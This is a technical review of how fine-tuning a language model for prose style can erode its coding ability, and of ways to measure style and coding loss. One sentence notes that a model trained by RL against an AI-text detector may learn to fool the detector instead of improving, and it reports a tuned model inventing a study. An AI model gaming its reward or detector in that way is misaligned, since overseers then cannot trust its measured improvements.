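The same formula gives a rough lower limit on how much a style fine-tune must change a model. When the untuned control in Breslow's Unslopper test rewrote 100 stories, the detector labelled 99 of them as AI. If one rewrite in 100 already passes, then $P$ is 0.01, and making every rewrite pass requires a divergence of at least $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ per story. For a story of about 1,000 tokens, that is less than 0.005 per token. Learning a style could therefore require a much smaller change to the model than SFT on human text produces.

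That figure is based on a single story, and reaching the limit would be hard. When 99 attempts in 100 earn no reward, a model trained with RL learns slowly, and it may learn to fool the detector instead of writing better. A more unusual style would also have a higher limit. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found in a simplified simulation that even a model trained with RL began to forget when the target was far from the starting point.

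### When the method stays the same and the wording changes

In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) kept the training method the same and varied the wording of the training answers. They trained LoRA adapters on either Python problems or competition maths. The answers came from the original datasets, from the model's rephrasing of those answers, or from the model's own attempts, which they filtered for correctness.

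They also tried a fourth version, which kept the dataset answers but left surprising tokens out of the training loss. These were tokens to which the model gave a probability below 0.4, between a fifth and a quarter of the total. The table gives the average relative change on tests other than the one the model trained for:

| Training answers | Llama 3 8B, Python | Llama 3 8B, maths | Gemma 2 2B, Python | Gemma 2 2B, maths |
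|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the dataset | −34.7% | −14.1% | −38.2% | −36.7% |
| Model's own rephrasing | −5.3% | −1.1% | −3.2% | −14.1% |
| Model's own attempts | +3.1% | +0.3% | −8.1% | −1.7% |
| Dataset answers without surprising tokens | −0.2% | −0.3% | +0.4% | −2.9% |

For the models trained on maths, these other tests include Python problems and database queries, so the averages cover some code. Rephrasing the solutions removed most of the harm, although the training method and the problems stayed the same. But the rephrased solutions may have differed in more than wording, because Wu and colleagues checked that each one reached the right result but didn't check the steps. Training Gemma on its rephrased maths solutions made it 29% worse at maths, possibly because of faulty steps.

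Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, got a similar result in maths. Training Llama-3.1-8B on existing solutions lowered its average on five maths tests from 15.4% to 11.4%, while training it on solutions mostly in its own words raised the average to 19.1%. But the model had found more than half of those solutions itself, so the content had changed as well as the wording. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) extends the idea by using RL to train a model that rewrites the data before SFT.

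Training on human text is likely to cause more problems than training on text from another model. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) reports that human answers were much less predictable to two chat models than answers from GPT-4, Claude or the other chat model. In Wu and colleagues' Python data, Llama gave a typical token in the dataset's answers a probability of about 21%, compared with 86% for a typical token in its own answers.

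These remedies are of little use to someone who wants the model to learn the style. Rephrasing a novelist's prose in the model's own words would remove the style before training began. Leaving out the surprising tokens would probably remove most of it too, because a writer's style lies largely in the words the model wouldn't have produced.

### When the wording is already the model's own

If unfamiliar wording caused all the harm, SFT on a model's own answers would be safe. Chen and colleagues tested this by training small models in three ways: SFT on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama, SFT on correct answers the small model itself had written before training, and RL. The table shows the average drop on other tasks, none of which was coding, in percentage points.

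| Model and training task | Teacher's answers | Own answers | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, following instructions | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, general knowledge | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, arithmetic | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, following instructions | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, general knowledge | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, arithmetic | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

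Training the two models on their own answers harmed them less than training them on the teacher's answers in three cases and more in the other three. Both models were trained at a high learning rate, which probably made the losses worse. The learning rate for the 8-billion-parameter Llama was 20 times lower, but that model still lost 28 to 39 points after SFT on the teacher's answers, compared with at most 3.4 points after RL.

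Chen and colleagues had the model generate new answers as it changed during training, with a fresh set at the start of each pass through the data. SFT on these answers matched or beat the target score of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. This takes much less compute than RL, which needs new answers at every step.

The results also weaken the claim that KL predicts forgetting. Across all of Chen and colleagues' models, methods and tasks, the correlation between the two was 0.52, so a straight-line fit would explain about 27% of the variation. By their KL estimate, training Llama on its own general-knowledge answers changed it less than training it on the teacher's answers, yet it caused more forgetting.

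Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) provides a still cleaner test. The company had Qwen3-32B answer a broad set of chat prompts, then trained the same model on its unfiltered answers. The model had no new style or content to learn, but it got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The company suggests this happens because any finite batch of samples differs slightly from the model's true probabilities. The first update therefore changes the model a little, and from then on it is training on answers from an older version of itself.

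*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) compares two ways of training a model on LiveCodeBench's contest problems, using the model itself, with extra feedback in its context, as the teacher. SFT on the teacher's successful answers improved the model less on the contest problems than on-policy training with the teacher, and caused more forgetting on three general tests. Since the teaching came from a similar source in both cases, this suggests that the training method caused the difference.

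### Learning a style on-policy

On-policy self-distillation may be the most promising approach for style. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use one copy of the model as the teacher and give it an example of the desired behaviour. A second copy, which doesn't see the example, writes its own answer and learns to match the teacher's token probabilities on that answer. They report higher scores on new tasks and substantially less forgetting than with SFT. They call the method SDFT, but *iSDFT* (2026) points out that an earlier off-policy method uses the same name.

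To teach a style this way, a developer would put passages by the chosen author in the teacher's prompt. The student could then learn only as much of the style as the teacher can imitate from those passages, which may not be enough. In the Llama-2 experiments with ten authors, fine-tuning produced more recognisable imitations than prompting with excerpts did.

On-policy training doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its existing abilities either. *iSDFT* cites a 2026 study in which a model that kept learning new things forgot more and drifted further after on-policy supervision.

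### Repairing a model after training

Thinking Machines also tested whether a developer can restore an ability that a model has lost. The company trained Qwen3-8B on internal documents to answer questions about the business. This training taught facts rather than style, but it still lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 85% to 45%.

To repair the model, Thinking Machines used the original Qwen3-8B as a teacher. The damaged model, or student, wrote answers to general chat prompts, and the teacher calculated the probability it would have given each token. Training then penalised each token $x_t$ by

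$$\log p_{\text{student}}(x_t) - \log p_{\text{teacher}}(x_t).$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the penalty is 2.3. If the two probabilities are equal, the penalty is zero. This method gives the student feedback on every token, whereas RL usually gives one reward for a whole answer.

| Qwen3-8B | Questions about the company | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
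| Before training | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The repair brought the IFEval score to within 2 points of the original, and knowledge of the company also rose. Thinking Machines reports in its documentation that IFEval recovered within about 100 steps, which suggests that much of the ability was still in the model, or at least easy to relearn. However, the repair started from the mixed-data model, which had lost only 6 points, so the experiment doesn't show that distillation alone could reverse the 40-point drop.

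Using the original model to repair a style fine-tune would teach back its old writing habits along with its old abilities. KuaiRP's developers avoided this by doing the reverse and teaching the original model to play characters. Another option is to distil only on coding prompts, where the old habits matter less. That might restore the coding without changing the prose, but Thinking Machines tested neither style nor code.

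### LoRA, learning rate and number of updates

Many developers use LoRA hoping to limit forgetting. The best-known evidence is from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024), which trained models on code and maths. LoRA forgot less than training all the weights but usually learned less too. The two methods had roughly the same trade-off between learning and forgetting, so a developer could get a similar result by training all the weights more gently.

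Newer results mostly agree. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested BERT, a small older model that classifies text. After BERT learned several tasks in a row, its scores on the earlier ones had dropped by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA, but its final accuracy was 5 points lower with LoRA. When Thinking Machines used LoRA to train a model on its own documents, the model learned less about the company than with full fine-tuning and still got worse at following instructions.

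*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026), however, found that full fine-tuning at a small learning rate tended to learn more and forget less than LoRA. In the same experiments, rank-64 adapters forgot more than rank-256 ones, mainly because the larger adapter failed at the highest learning rate and its result came from a lower one. An apparent effect of rank can therefore be due to learning rate.

Chen and colleagues found that cutting the learning rate to a tenth reduced forgetting, but the model then fell short of its target score, even after more passes through the data.

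The number of updates also affects how much a model forgets. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), a model training on maths with LoRA kept improving until about the twelfth pass through the data, and by then it had lost about 5.5 points on its earlier abilities. A larger model did best after seven passes, by which point it had lost 5.4 points. Someone who stops training when the new skill peaks will therefore overlook some forgetting.

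A low LoRA rank doesn't confine the damage to subjects related to the training data. In *Capacity-Gated Forgetting in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Narula, Sharma and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical exam questions and tested it on 57 subjects. Forgetting was uniform across subjects until the rank reached roughly the width of the model, and above that it depended on how close a subject was to medicine. The usual ranks of 8 to 64 are far below that width, which is several thousand. If the finding extends to style, fine-tuning on fiction at the usual ranks could harm coding even though the two have little in common.

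Part of the damage may be reversible without further training. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* traces much of LoRA's forgetting to a few strong new directions that LoRA, unlike full fine-tuning, adds to the weight matrices. Weakening these "intruder dimensions" recovered much of the model's fit to its original training text and barely affected performance on the new task. It is an open question whether this would also preserve a writing style.

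### The FORM model

*LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (Chargeishvili, 2026) describes a fine-tune that did little measured harm. FORM is a language that particle physicists use for very long algebraic expressions. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B couldn't write a single working FORM program without documentation. Chargeishvili trained a rank-16 adapter on 4,633 examples, mostly code written by a larger model and checked by running it. The fine-tuned model produced exactly the right output on 97.7% of 664 tasks.

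| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 63.4% | 62.8% |
| GSM8K (200 problems) | 92.0% | 90.5% |
| MMLU | 76.5% | 73.9% |

The HumanEval loss is one problem out of 164, and the GSM8K loss is three out of 200, so both could be due to chance. The MMLU loss is probably real, because that test had 9,183 questions.

The FORM result is evidence against the idea that unfamiliar text always does serious damage. FORM was about as unfamiliar to Qwen as code can be, the data were off-policy, and training made five passes at a fairly high learning rate. By comparison, training the same starting model on Shi and colleagues' ChatGPT conversations lowered its HumanEval score by 12 or 13 points. One likely reason for the difference is that most of the FORM examples were programs, so training kept exercising skills that HumanEval tests.

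Chargeishvili credits the low-rank adapter with preventing forgetting. That may be right, but the experiment can't show it, because no comparison run trained all the weights on the same examples.

### Mixing in other data

The simplest protection is to mix examples of old abilities into the training data. In the Thinking Machines experiment, replacing 30% of the documents with chat examples reduced the drop in IFEval score from 40 points to 6, but the model also learned less about the company. No mixture kept the original IFEval score, not even one made entirely of chat data.

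Thinking Machines had no access to Qwen's original training data, so it substituted Qwen3-8B's own answers to the chat prompts. These preserved chat ability better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B, which fits the evidence that training a model on its own text does less harm. Hobbyists can therefore make suitable data without knowing how a model was trained.

The obvious data to mix into a style fine-tune is coding problems with correct answers from the starting model. That model's general chat answers would be riskier, since they would reinforce the habits the developer wants to remove. No one seems to have measured how much coding data a prose fine-tune needs. CapTrack's results are a reason for caution, because removing the general examples from its legal data helped some abilities and hurt others.

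Chargeishvili also trained a version only on FORM tasks with one definite output. It scored 96.1% on such tasks, nearly as high as the main model, but only 29% of its programs ran when the instructions were more open-ended, compared with 83% for the version trained on mixed data. Chargeishvili describes this as destroying an ability, but the starting model scored zero on the open-ended tasks, so the result is better evidence that narrow data teach a narrow skill than that they cause forgetting.

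### An experiment that would separate the causes

To test whether a prose style itself harms coding, a researcher could write two answers to each of several thousand prompts, one in the target style and one in the starting model's own style. Both answers would present the same facts in the same order and at about the same length. The researcher should rewrite both from a common draft, so that any errors from rewriting affect both sets.

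The researcher would then train two copies of the model with the same method and number of steps, and test both copies and the starting model on code. At the same learning rate, the copy trained on the target style will probably move further from the starting model than the other copy. The researcher should therefore repeat the training at several learning rates, measure each run's KL divergence from the starting model on the same prompts, and also compare pairs of runs with equal KL divergence.

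If the target style harms coding more at equal training steps but not at equal KL divergence from the starting model, it is harmful only because it is far from the model's usual writing. Methods that reach the style with less KL divergence should then help. If it does more harm even at equal KL, something about the style itself is interfering with code, and staying close to the starting model won't be enough. If both copies lose the same amount of coding ability at equal steps, the training procedure is probably the cause.

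A third copy of the model should learn the same target style through on-policy training. If it writes as well as the SFT copy and codes as well as the starting model, a developer can avoid the harm by changing the training method, regardless of the results from the first two copies.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment in full. Wu and colleagues come closest. They compared dataset answers with the model's own rephrasing and included code in their tests, but they taught maths and programming rather than prose style and didn't match the runs on KL. Chen and colleagues measured KL but didn't match it or test code. The warmth study's cold control used the same conversations in two styles, but neither style was the model's own, and the study didn't test code. TESSY tested code, but it varied the style of a model's reasoning.

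Chargeishvili's fine-tune took about 35 minutes on one graphics processor, so a dozen training runs of that size would take about seven hours. Preparing two sets of answers that differ only in style would be harder than running the training.

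## How to measure writing style and quality

Anyone testing whether a style fine-tune worked first has to decide what counts as better writing, because prose, unlike a program, can't be checked by running it. Readers also disagree. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) cites earlier research in which people's preferences between answers matched at most 70% to 80% of the time.

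Some habits, such as using em dashes, are easy to count, but avoiding them is only part of writing well. A story with no overused phrases can still be dull or not what the user asked for. Other measures are also incomplete, so a model trained to do well on one may get worse in ways that measure doesn't detect.

### Counting habits

The simplest measure is a count of unwanted words and patterns. It costs almost nothing and always gives the same result for the same text. Antislop's frequency ratio finds the patterns automatically. Kannike instead wrote a list by hand, based on a style guide. Besides the usual em dashes and lists of three, it includes rhetorical questions that the writer answers at once and words like "delve". If habit $h$ has weight $w_h$ and appears $n_h$ times in a text of $N$ words, a weighted count per thousand words is

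$$\frac{1000}{N}\sum_h w_h n_h.$$

On Kannike's scale, human writing usually scores under 15.

A list like this can only contain habits that somebody has noticed. In *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning* (May 2026), the developer Rosmine compared GPT-5's answers with human web pages. About 5 times as many GPT-5 texts as human texts contained an em dash, but about 45 times as many contained the word "corridors". Rosmine also compared two sets of human texts and found "file" in about 4 times as many texts in one set as in the other. The use of uncommon words varies a lot with the topic, so a ratio of 4 may mean nothing without a comparison between human texts.

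### Kannike's de-slopped model

The early rounds of Kannike's project, published in October 2026, show that a habit count can improve while the writing gets worse. In each round, a teacher built from the best methods so far answered 288 prompts. Kannike kept the answers that passed a set of checks and trained Qwen3-4B to produce them without special instructions. The first round cut the slop score to about 20.

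In the second round, the teacher was the first-round model with the four-neuron edit and a prompt asking for plain style. Kannike trained the next model on the teacher's 171 best answers. That model scored 9.9, and 80% of its answers fell within the human range.

Many of the answers were nonetheless bad. An opinion piece about a company's new customer database never took a position. A blog post about moving to a new city turned into a third-person story about a family with a leaking apartment, and a piece about houseplants cited a study the model had made up. The model also joined sentences with ", which" or ", so" 28 times as often as the original, a habit the detector didn't check for. The teacher had been prompted to use those words, and two rounds of imitation had amplified the habit.

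Kannike then wrote rules to check whether an answer did what the prompt asked. For example, an opinion piece had to state a position early, and a personal reflection had to use the first person. For the third round, the teacher wrote three answers to each prompt, and Kannike kept only those that scored under 12 and passed every check.

| | Starting model | Second round | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|
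| Slop score per 1,000 words | 121 | 9.9 | 12.5 |
| Answers in the human range | not given | 80% | 68% |
| Answers that fit the task | 78% | 60% | 80% |

The added rules seem to have fixed the worst problem while increasing slop only a little, if at all. The released model scored 10.2 in one run and 12.5 in another, a difference Kannike attributes to random sampling, so the rise from 9.9 to 12.5 could also be noise. The recovery in task fit is larger, but it amounts to eight answers if Kannike measured it on the same 40 test prompts as the slop score. The same rules were also used to select the training data, so the model was in effect trained for this test.

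Kannike also checked every version for damage, using a 30-question factual quiz, a search for broken output such as sentences without capital letters, and a measure of drift. Drift is how far the model's predictions on 22 passages of human prose had moved from the starting model's. The released model drifted about a third as much as one whose internal activity Kannike altered while it was writing. These checks can detect a badly damaged model, but they didn't prevent the second round's failures and don't test coding.

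Kannike acknowledges that the released model's voice is flat and its personal pieces read like diary entries. It also still invents people and places. No blind test with readers has yet shown whether they prefer it to the original.

### Comparing distributions

A developer can measure how closely a model's texts as a whole resemble human ones, instead of listing bad habits. Rosmine used two such measures to evaluate Distribution Fine Tuning (DFT), a training method meant to make a model's outputs match the distribution of its training texts more closely than SFT does.

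The first compares word frequencies. If token $i$ makes up a fraction $p_i$ of the human text and $q_i$ of the model's text, the distance is

$$\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2}.$$

Because this formula squares each difference, common words dominate the sum. If a word's share rises from 4% to 4.4%, it adds 0.000016. A stray character whose share rises from zero to 0.01% adds 0.00000001, 1/1,600 as much, although a reader would notice it immediately. In one SFT model that Rosmine examined, ten very common tokens, including "the", "is" and the full stop, made up 87% of the squared distance.

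The second measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares content. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. A function $k$ then gives each pair of texts a similarity, which is 1 for identical lists and approaches 0 as they move apart. For human texts $x$ and $x'$ and model texts $y$ and $y'$,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

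where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over pairs. In words, it is the average similarity between two human texts, plus the average similarity between two model texts, minus twice the average similarity between a human text and a model text. Suppose these averages are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.35. The result is 0.30 + 0.50 − 0.70 = 0.10. If the model wrote exactly as people do, all three averages would be equal and the result would be zero. A model that keeps writing the same kind of text gets a worse score because its second average is too high.

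Rosmine trained Qwen3 models on 185,000 web documents, such as blog posts and news articles, and tested them on other documents. The table below gives results for the 14-billion-parameter version. The SFT row shows the best result on each measure across all settings tried, so no single SFT model did this well on every measure. For the last column, GPT-5.4-mini chose between a model's text and a human's.

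| | Word-frequency distance | MMD | Judge chose the model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best SFT results | 0.0039 | 0.037 | 24.5% |
| DFT | 0.0036 | 0.018 | 40% |
| Claude 4.6, no extra training | 0.023 | 0.16 | 94% |
| GPT-5.4, no extra training | 0.035 | 0.11 | 98% |

DFT halved the MMD and brought the judge's choices much closer to an even split, but it hardly changed the word frequencies. A second table in the post lists 36.5% instead of 40% for what seems to be the same model. The judge saw only 400 texts, so chance could explain the difference between the two figures.

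The distances in the last two rows aren't a fair comparison, because nobody had trained those models to imitate these web pages. The judge preferred GPT-5.4 to the human writers 98% of the time, although by MMD its texts were about six times as far from human writing as DFT's. GPT-5.4 may well write better than an average web page, but the judge is from the same model family, and Rosmine notes that judge models tend to prefer text by language models, especially their own.

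A good average can also hide obvious faults. SFT came closest to human word frequencies at a temperature of 1.0, and these were the results of simple checks on its texts:

| | Texts with non-English characters | Texts with three sentences in a row that start with the same word |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.1% | 17.4% |
| SFT, temperature 0.7 | 1% | 53.3% |
| SFT, temperature 1.0 | 36.45% | 16.3% |
| DFT | 8.1% | 18.6% |

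At temperature 1.0, the SFT model used common words about as often as people do and was no more repetitive, but over a third of its texts contained stray characters from other languages. One essay on Adam Smith had a Chinese character and a Korean one in the middle. Lowering the temperature mostly fixed this but made the prose repetitive. DFT gives a better compromise, though about one in twelve of its texts still contains stray characters.

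DFT is proprietary. Rosmine offers to train other people's models with it as a service but hasn't published the algorithm, so outsiders can't reproduce the results or check how it affects coding. The post includes results only for writing.

### AI-text detectors

A detector estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. It can pick up patterns that nobody has listed, so it is useful for checking whether a style fine-tune had any effect. It doesn't measure quality, because clumsy human writing should pass too. In Breslow's Unslopper test, the detector rated the rewritten stories as far more human than the originals, but they scored lower for quality.

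Rosmine's results show even more clearly that relying on a detector can make imitating human writing look like a solved problem when it isn't. Pangram, the detector Breslow also used, rated a sample of 100 DFT outputs as 100% human. If the sample was typical, about eight of those outputs contained stray foreign characters, a fault that only one human text in a thousand had.

### How well judge models agree with people

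A judge model can compare thousands of texts and consider qualities that nobody knows how to count. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested how often judges agree with people, using 2,480 pairs of human-written stories from a Reddit forum. In each pair, the story with clearly more upvotes counted as the better one. The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the upvotes 73% of the time, while two small open models agreed 58% and 60% of the time. Judges trained on 43,827 similar pairs reached 78%.

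Fein and colleagues first had to remove a length effect. The more popular story was also the longer one in 65% of the original pairs, so a judge could have beaten the small open models by choosing the longer text. The researchers dropped pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. Judges can also favour a text because of its position, so the researchers showed each pair to the off-the-shelf judges in both orders and averaged the results. *EnGRICH* (2026) does the same in a newer evaluation.

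Judge models did worse in Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues' *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a test with 1,800 pairs of texts written by language models, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Both texts in a pair are grammatical, factually accurate and similar in length. Trained annotators scored them for creativity, style and emotional effect, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better. Fourteen judge models agreed with the annotators 53.9% of the time on average, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

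The scores behind that average vary widely. In English, Doubao-1.5-Pro agreed with people 68.7% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7%, both far above chance on 1,200 pairs, while OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1%. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a small model trained as a judge, reached 81.8%. The abstract gives this figure for all the trained judges that write out their reasoning before choosing, but the other two scored between 50% and 63%. In LitBench, by contrast, written reasoning lowered a trained judge's accuracy from 78% to 72%, so it isn't clear that writing out the reasoning first helps.

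Ying and colleagues also stress how much the results vary by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people on 80% of the English poetry pairs but only 34.8% of the script pairs. These percentages are consistent with samples of just 25 poetry pairs and 23 script pairs, so much of the difference could be due to chance. But 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50% on the same scripts, which suggests that the judges have similar preferences that differ from the annotators'.

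The difference between the two benchmarks matters for style fine-tuning, where the judge has to compare texts by models rather than by people. In a further experiment that supports this, Fein and colleagues had two OpenAI models write new stories for 40 prompts, and their best trained judge picked the best and worst story for each. Crowd workers preferred the story it ranked best 57% of the time and the one it ranked worst 41% of the time, a small margin between the top and bottom of a large set. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

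Newer results are mixed. *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7% agreement for a trained judge on what appears to be LitBench, since the 73.1% it lists for Claude 3.7 Sonnet matches LitBench's figure. *CLIN* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 with people's preferences on short Persian literary texts and found correlations of only 0.13 to 0.19 for creativity.

### Noise and bias in judges

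Random mistakes by a judge shrink a real difference. If people prefer the tuned model in a fraction $p$ of pairs, and the judge matches them with probability $a$ whichever text they prefer, then the judge prefers it in a fraction

$$ap + (1-a)(1-p).$$

When $a$ is 0.73, a true preference of 60% appears as 54.6%. More test pairs can still reveal a difference of that size, but asking the judge repeatedly about the same pair helps less. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) collects seven judgments for each comparison and notes that this averages out random variation in a judge's answers but not real disagreement about which text is better.

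Bias in the judge is worse, because it can reverse the result no matter how many pairs a tester uses. If the judge favors the polished phrasing that a fine-tune was meant to remove, a successful fine-tune loses. A judge that favors longer text can also make a model trained to write concisely lose. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues) separates a text's win rate into its desirability, which doesn't depend on length, and the amount of information it carries, which does.

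A judge's preference for its own writing is harder to measure. Chen, Wang and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Surface* that a judge may score its own answers highly because they really are better, so a tester needs an independent estimate of quality to detect bias. A simple precaution is to use judges from several companies. When Rosmine did this, every judge rated DFT above SFT, but by very different amounts. On a scale where 100 means an even split with human writers, DFT scored 4 points higher than SFT with GPT-5.5 as the judge and 30 points higher with Grok 4.3.

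Judges are more reliable when there is a right answer. *Correct Looks Better* turned five well-known benchmarks into open-ended questions and had judges compare the models' answers in pairs. The resulting rankings closely matched the models' accuracy (rank correlation above 0.9), and style had only a minor effect. Judges' weak results on creative writing therefore seem to be mainly a problem of taste rather than a general inability to compare texts.

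### EQ-Bench's creative writing test

The EQ-Bench creative writing leaderboard is one of the best-known uses of a judge model. Its current test, version 3, is designed around things that language models do badly, such as humour, romance, keeping track of where people are in a room, and unusual narrators. According to the guide *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*, a model answers 32 prompts three times each, and Claude Sonnet 4 scores the 96 answers. The judge then compares them with answers from models of similar rank on nine criteria and marks how large each win is. A rating system like the one in chess turns the wins into a score. A full run costs about $10.

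The test cuts every text to 4,000 characters, or roughly 700 English words, so that long answers don't win on length. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) found a median length of 1,102 words in 320 stories by ten of the leaderboard's top models, so the judge never sees the last third of a typical story, including the ending. *Spoiler Alert* argues that the test can't tell a great story from one that merely has good prose, mainly because its criteria don't cover tension enough. Cutting off the endings probably makes this worse.

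The test also controls for the order of the texts and instructs the judge to penalise showy vocabulary and excessive metaphor. It does not control for the judge's preference for its own writing. According to its documentation, the judge may also favour typical model phrases, so the leaderboard lists slop and repetition in separate columns. An older EQ-Bench project, described in *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs*, tests the judges and reports how much each one favours its own writing and that of related models.

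Surge AI disputes that the penalty for excess works, saying the test agreed with expert writers as little as 43% of the time. In one example, the judge chose a story that the experts had rejected, which had four metaphors in its first five sentences. The judge marked the story down for poetic overload and verbosity but gave it a strong win on all seven other criteria. Surge sells human evaluation, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and "as little as" suggests that 43% was the worst of several results. Surge also describes the judge as Claude 3.7, which may mean that it tested an older setup.

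The leaderboard partly measures general ability. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.77 between models' scores on the leaderboard and on MMLU-Pro. A model fine-tuned on style could therefore improve in style, lose some general ability and end up with the same score. A rating also means little on its own. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* explains, for another story benchmark, that ratings from pairwise comparisons depend on which other models are in the pool, so a model's rating can change even if its stories don't. EQ-Bench reduces this problem by fixing the scores of two models, but comparing the fine-tuned model directly with its starting model is a better way to measure the effect of fine-tuning.

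### Diversity across many outputs

All the judge tests above cover only one or two texts at a time, so they can miss faults that only show up across many. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four current models 20,000 times to write a story, using five simple wordings of the request. At least one of just 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" was in 51.2% of them, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. Per word of text, "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often as in contemporary novels.

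A reader who compares two stories will seldom notice that names and characters recur across the whole set. A single story about a lighthouse keeper called Elias has nothing wrong with it, and a judge might reasonably prefer it to the alternative. The name "Elara" was in 13.1% of the stories, so the chance that two random stories both contain it is under 2%, whereas about five stories in a sample of 40 would contain it.

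Hamilton and Mimno also traced the words through the public training data of OLMo 3, one of the models. Only 3.8% of the stories used after pretraining contained any of the 11 words. The cause is uncertain, but the result suggests that a small part of the training data can have a large effect on what a model writes. A style fine-tune on a few hundred examples could easily replace Elias with another overused word, much as Kannike's second round replaced the em dash with ", which".

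One way to measure diversity is to count how many stories contain the most common names and settings, as Hamilton and Mimno did. Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences a text shares with the model's other texts. In Rosmine's tests, it was 0.061 for human writing, about 0.08 for SFT and about 0.065 for DFT. However, a model can lower its self-BLEU by writing gibberish, so the measure is only useful alongside a check on quality. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared plots instead of words. Stories from ten models resembled each other more than human stories did, and neither a higher temperature nor instructions about what to avoid helped much.

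The prompts also affect the result. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), the average similarity between a model's texts was 0.682 with basic prompts and 0.580 when the prompts were detailed and gave each imaginary author a biography. Both models in a comparison therefore need the same prompts, preferably ones like those the user will write.

### Blind human comparison

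The most direct test is to ask people which text they prefer without telling them which model wrote it. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026) describes a sound procedure. Five evaluators in each field saw two outputs side by side, with the models' names hidden and the outputs in random order. They chose the one they preferred and explained why. The explanations can reveal a fault that nobody had thought to measure, such as an opinion piece that takes no position.

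Human votes have biases too. Arena, a site where the public votes on models' answers, found in 2024 that its rankings shifted noticeably when it adjusted for length and formatting, with GPT-4o-mini falling and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rising. Surge AI argues that visitors to such sites often vote after a few seconds, which rewards answers that make a strong first impression. For its own leaderboard, Surge AI had professional writers make over 5,000 blind comparisons, which is far beyond a hobbyist's budget.

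A smaller test can still show whether one fine-tune reads better than its starting model if the difference is large. With $n$ independent comparisons and no real preference, the standard error of the win rate is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. At about 200 comparisons, a 57% win rate, like the one in LitBench's study of new stories, is two standard errors from an even split. A tester would need about 400 comparisons for a good chance of detecting a true preference of that size, but only about 50 for a true preference of 70%. Ten people's votes on the same pair don't count as ten independent comparisons, because the pair may contain one model's best story and the other's worst. It therefore helps more to add prompts than to collect extra votes on the same pairs.

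If only one person will use the model, a blind test with that person as the sole reader is enough, because only their taste matters. A script can generate both models' answers to 50 of the person's own prompts, shuffle them, and hide the models' names until the test is over.

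## How to measure a loss in coding ability

Measuring a loss in coding should be easier than measuring style, because a computer can run a program and check its output. But a gap of a few points between two models can have many causes besides the fine-tune. The same model's score can change by several points from one run to the next, and by far more when it runs in a different harness.

### Choosing a coding test

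In short-function tests such as HumanEval and MBPP, the model writes one function from a description, and its code is run against a few checks. Contest tests such as LiveCodeBench and OJBench require long reasoning about an algorithm, so they are good at detecting damage to a model's reasoning. In repository repair, the model gets a real bug report and a project's source code and has to change the right files. Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of agentic work at the command line. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, each with its own environment, a human-written solution and tests (*Terminal-Bench*, 2026).

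| Intended use | Suitable test | Main weakness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single functions and short scripts | HumanEval+ or MBPP | Recent models solve nearly everything, and the problems are old enough to be in training data |
| Working out algorithms | The newest LiveCodeBench problems, or OJBench | Older problems are probably in training data |
| Fixing bugs in an existing project | SWE-bench Verified | Known to be in training data, and some tests reject correct fixes |
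| Running commands and editing files over many steps | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Nearly saturated for the strongest models, and has only 89 tasks |

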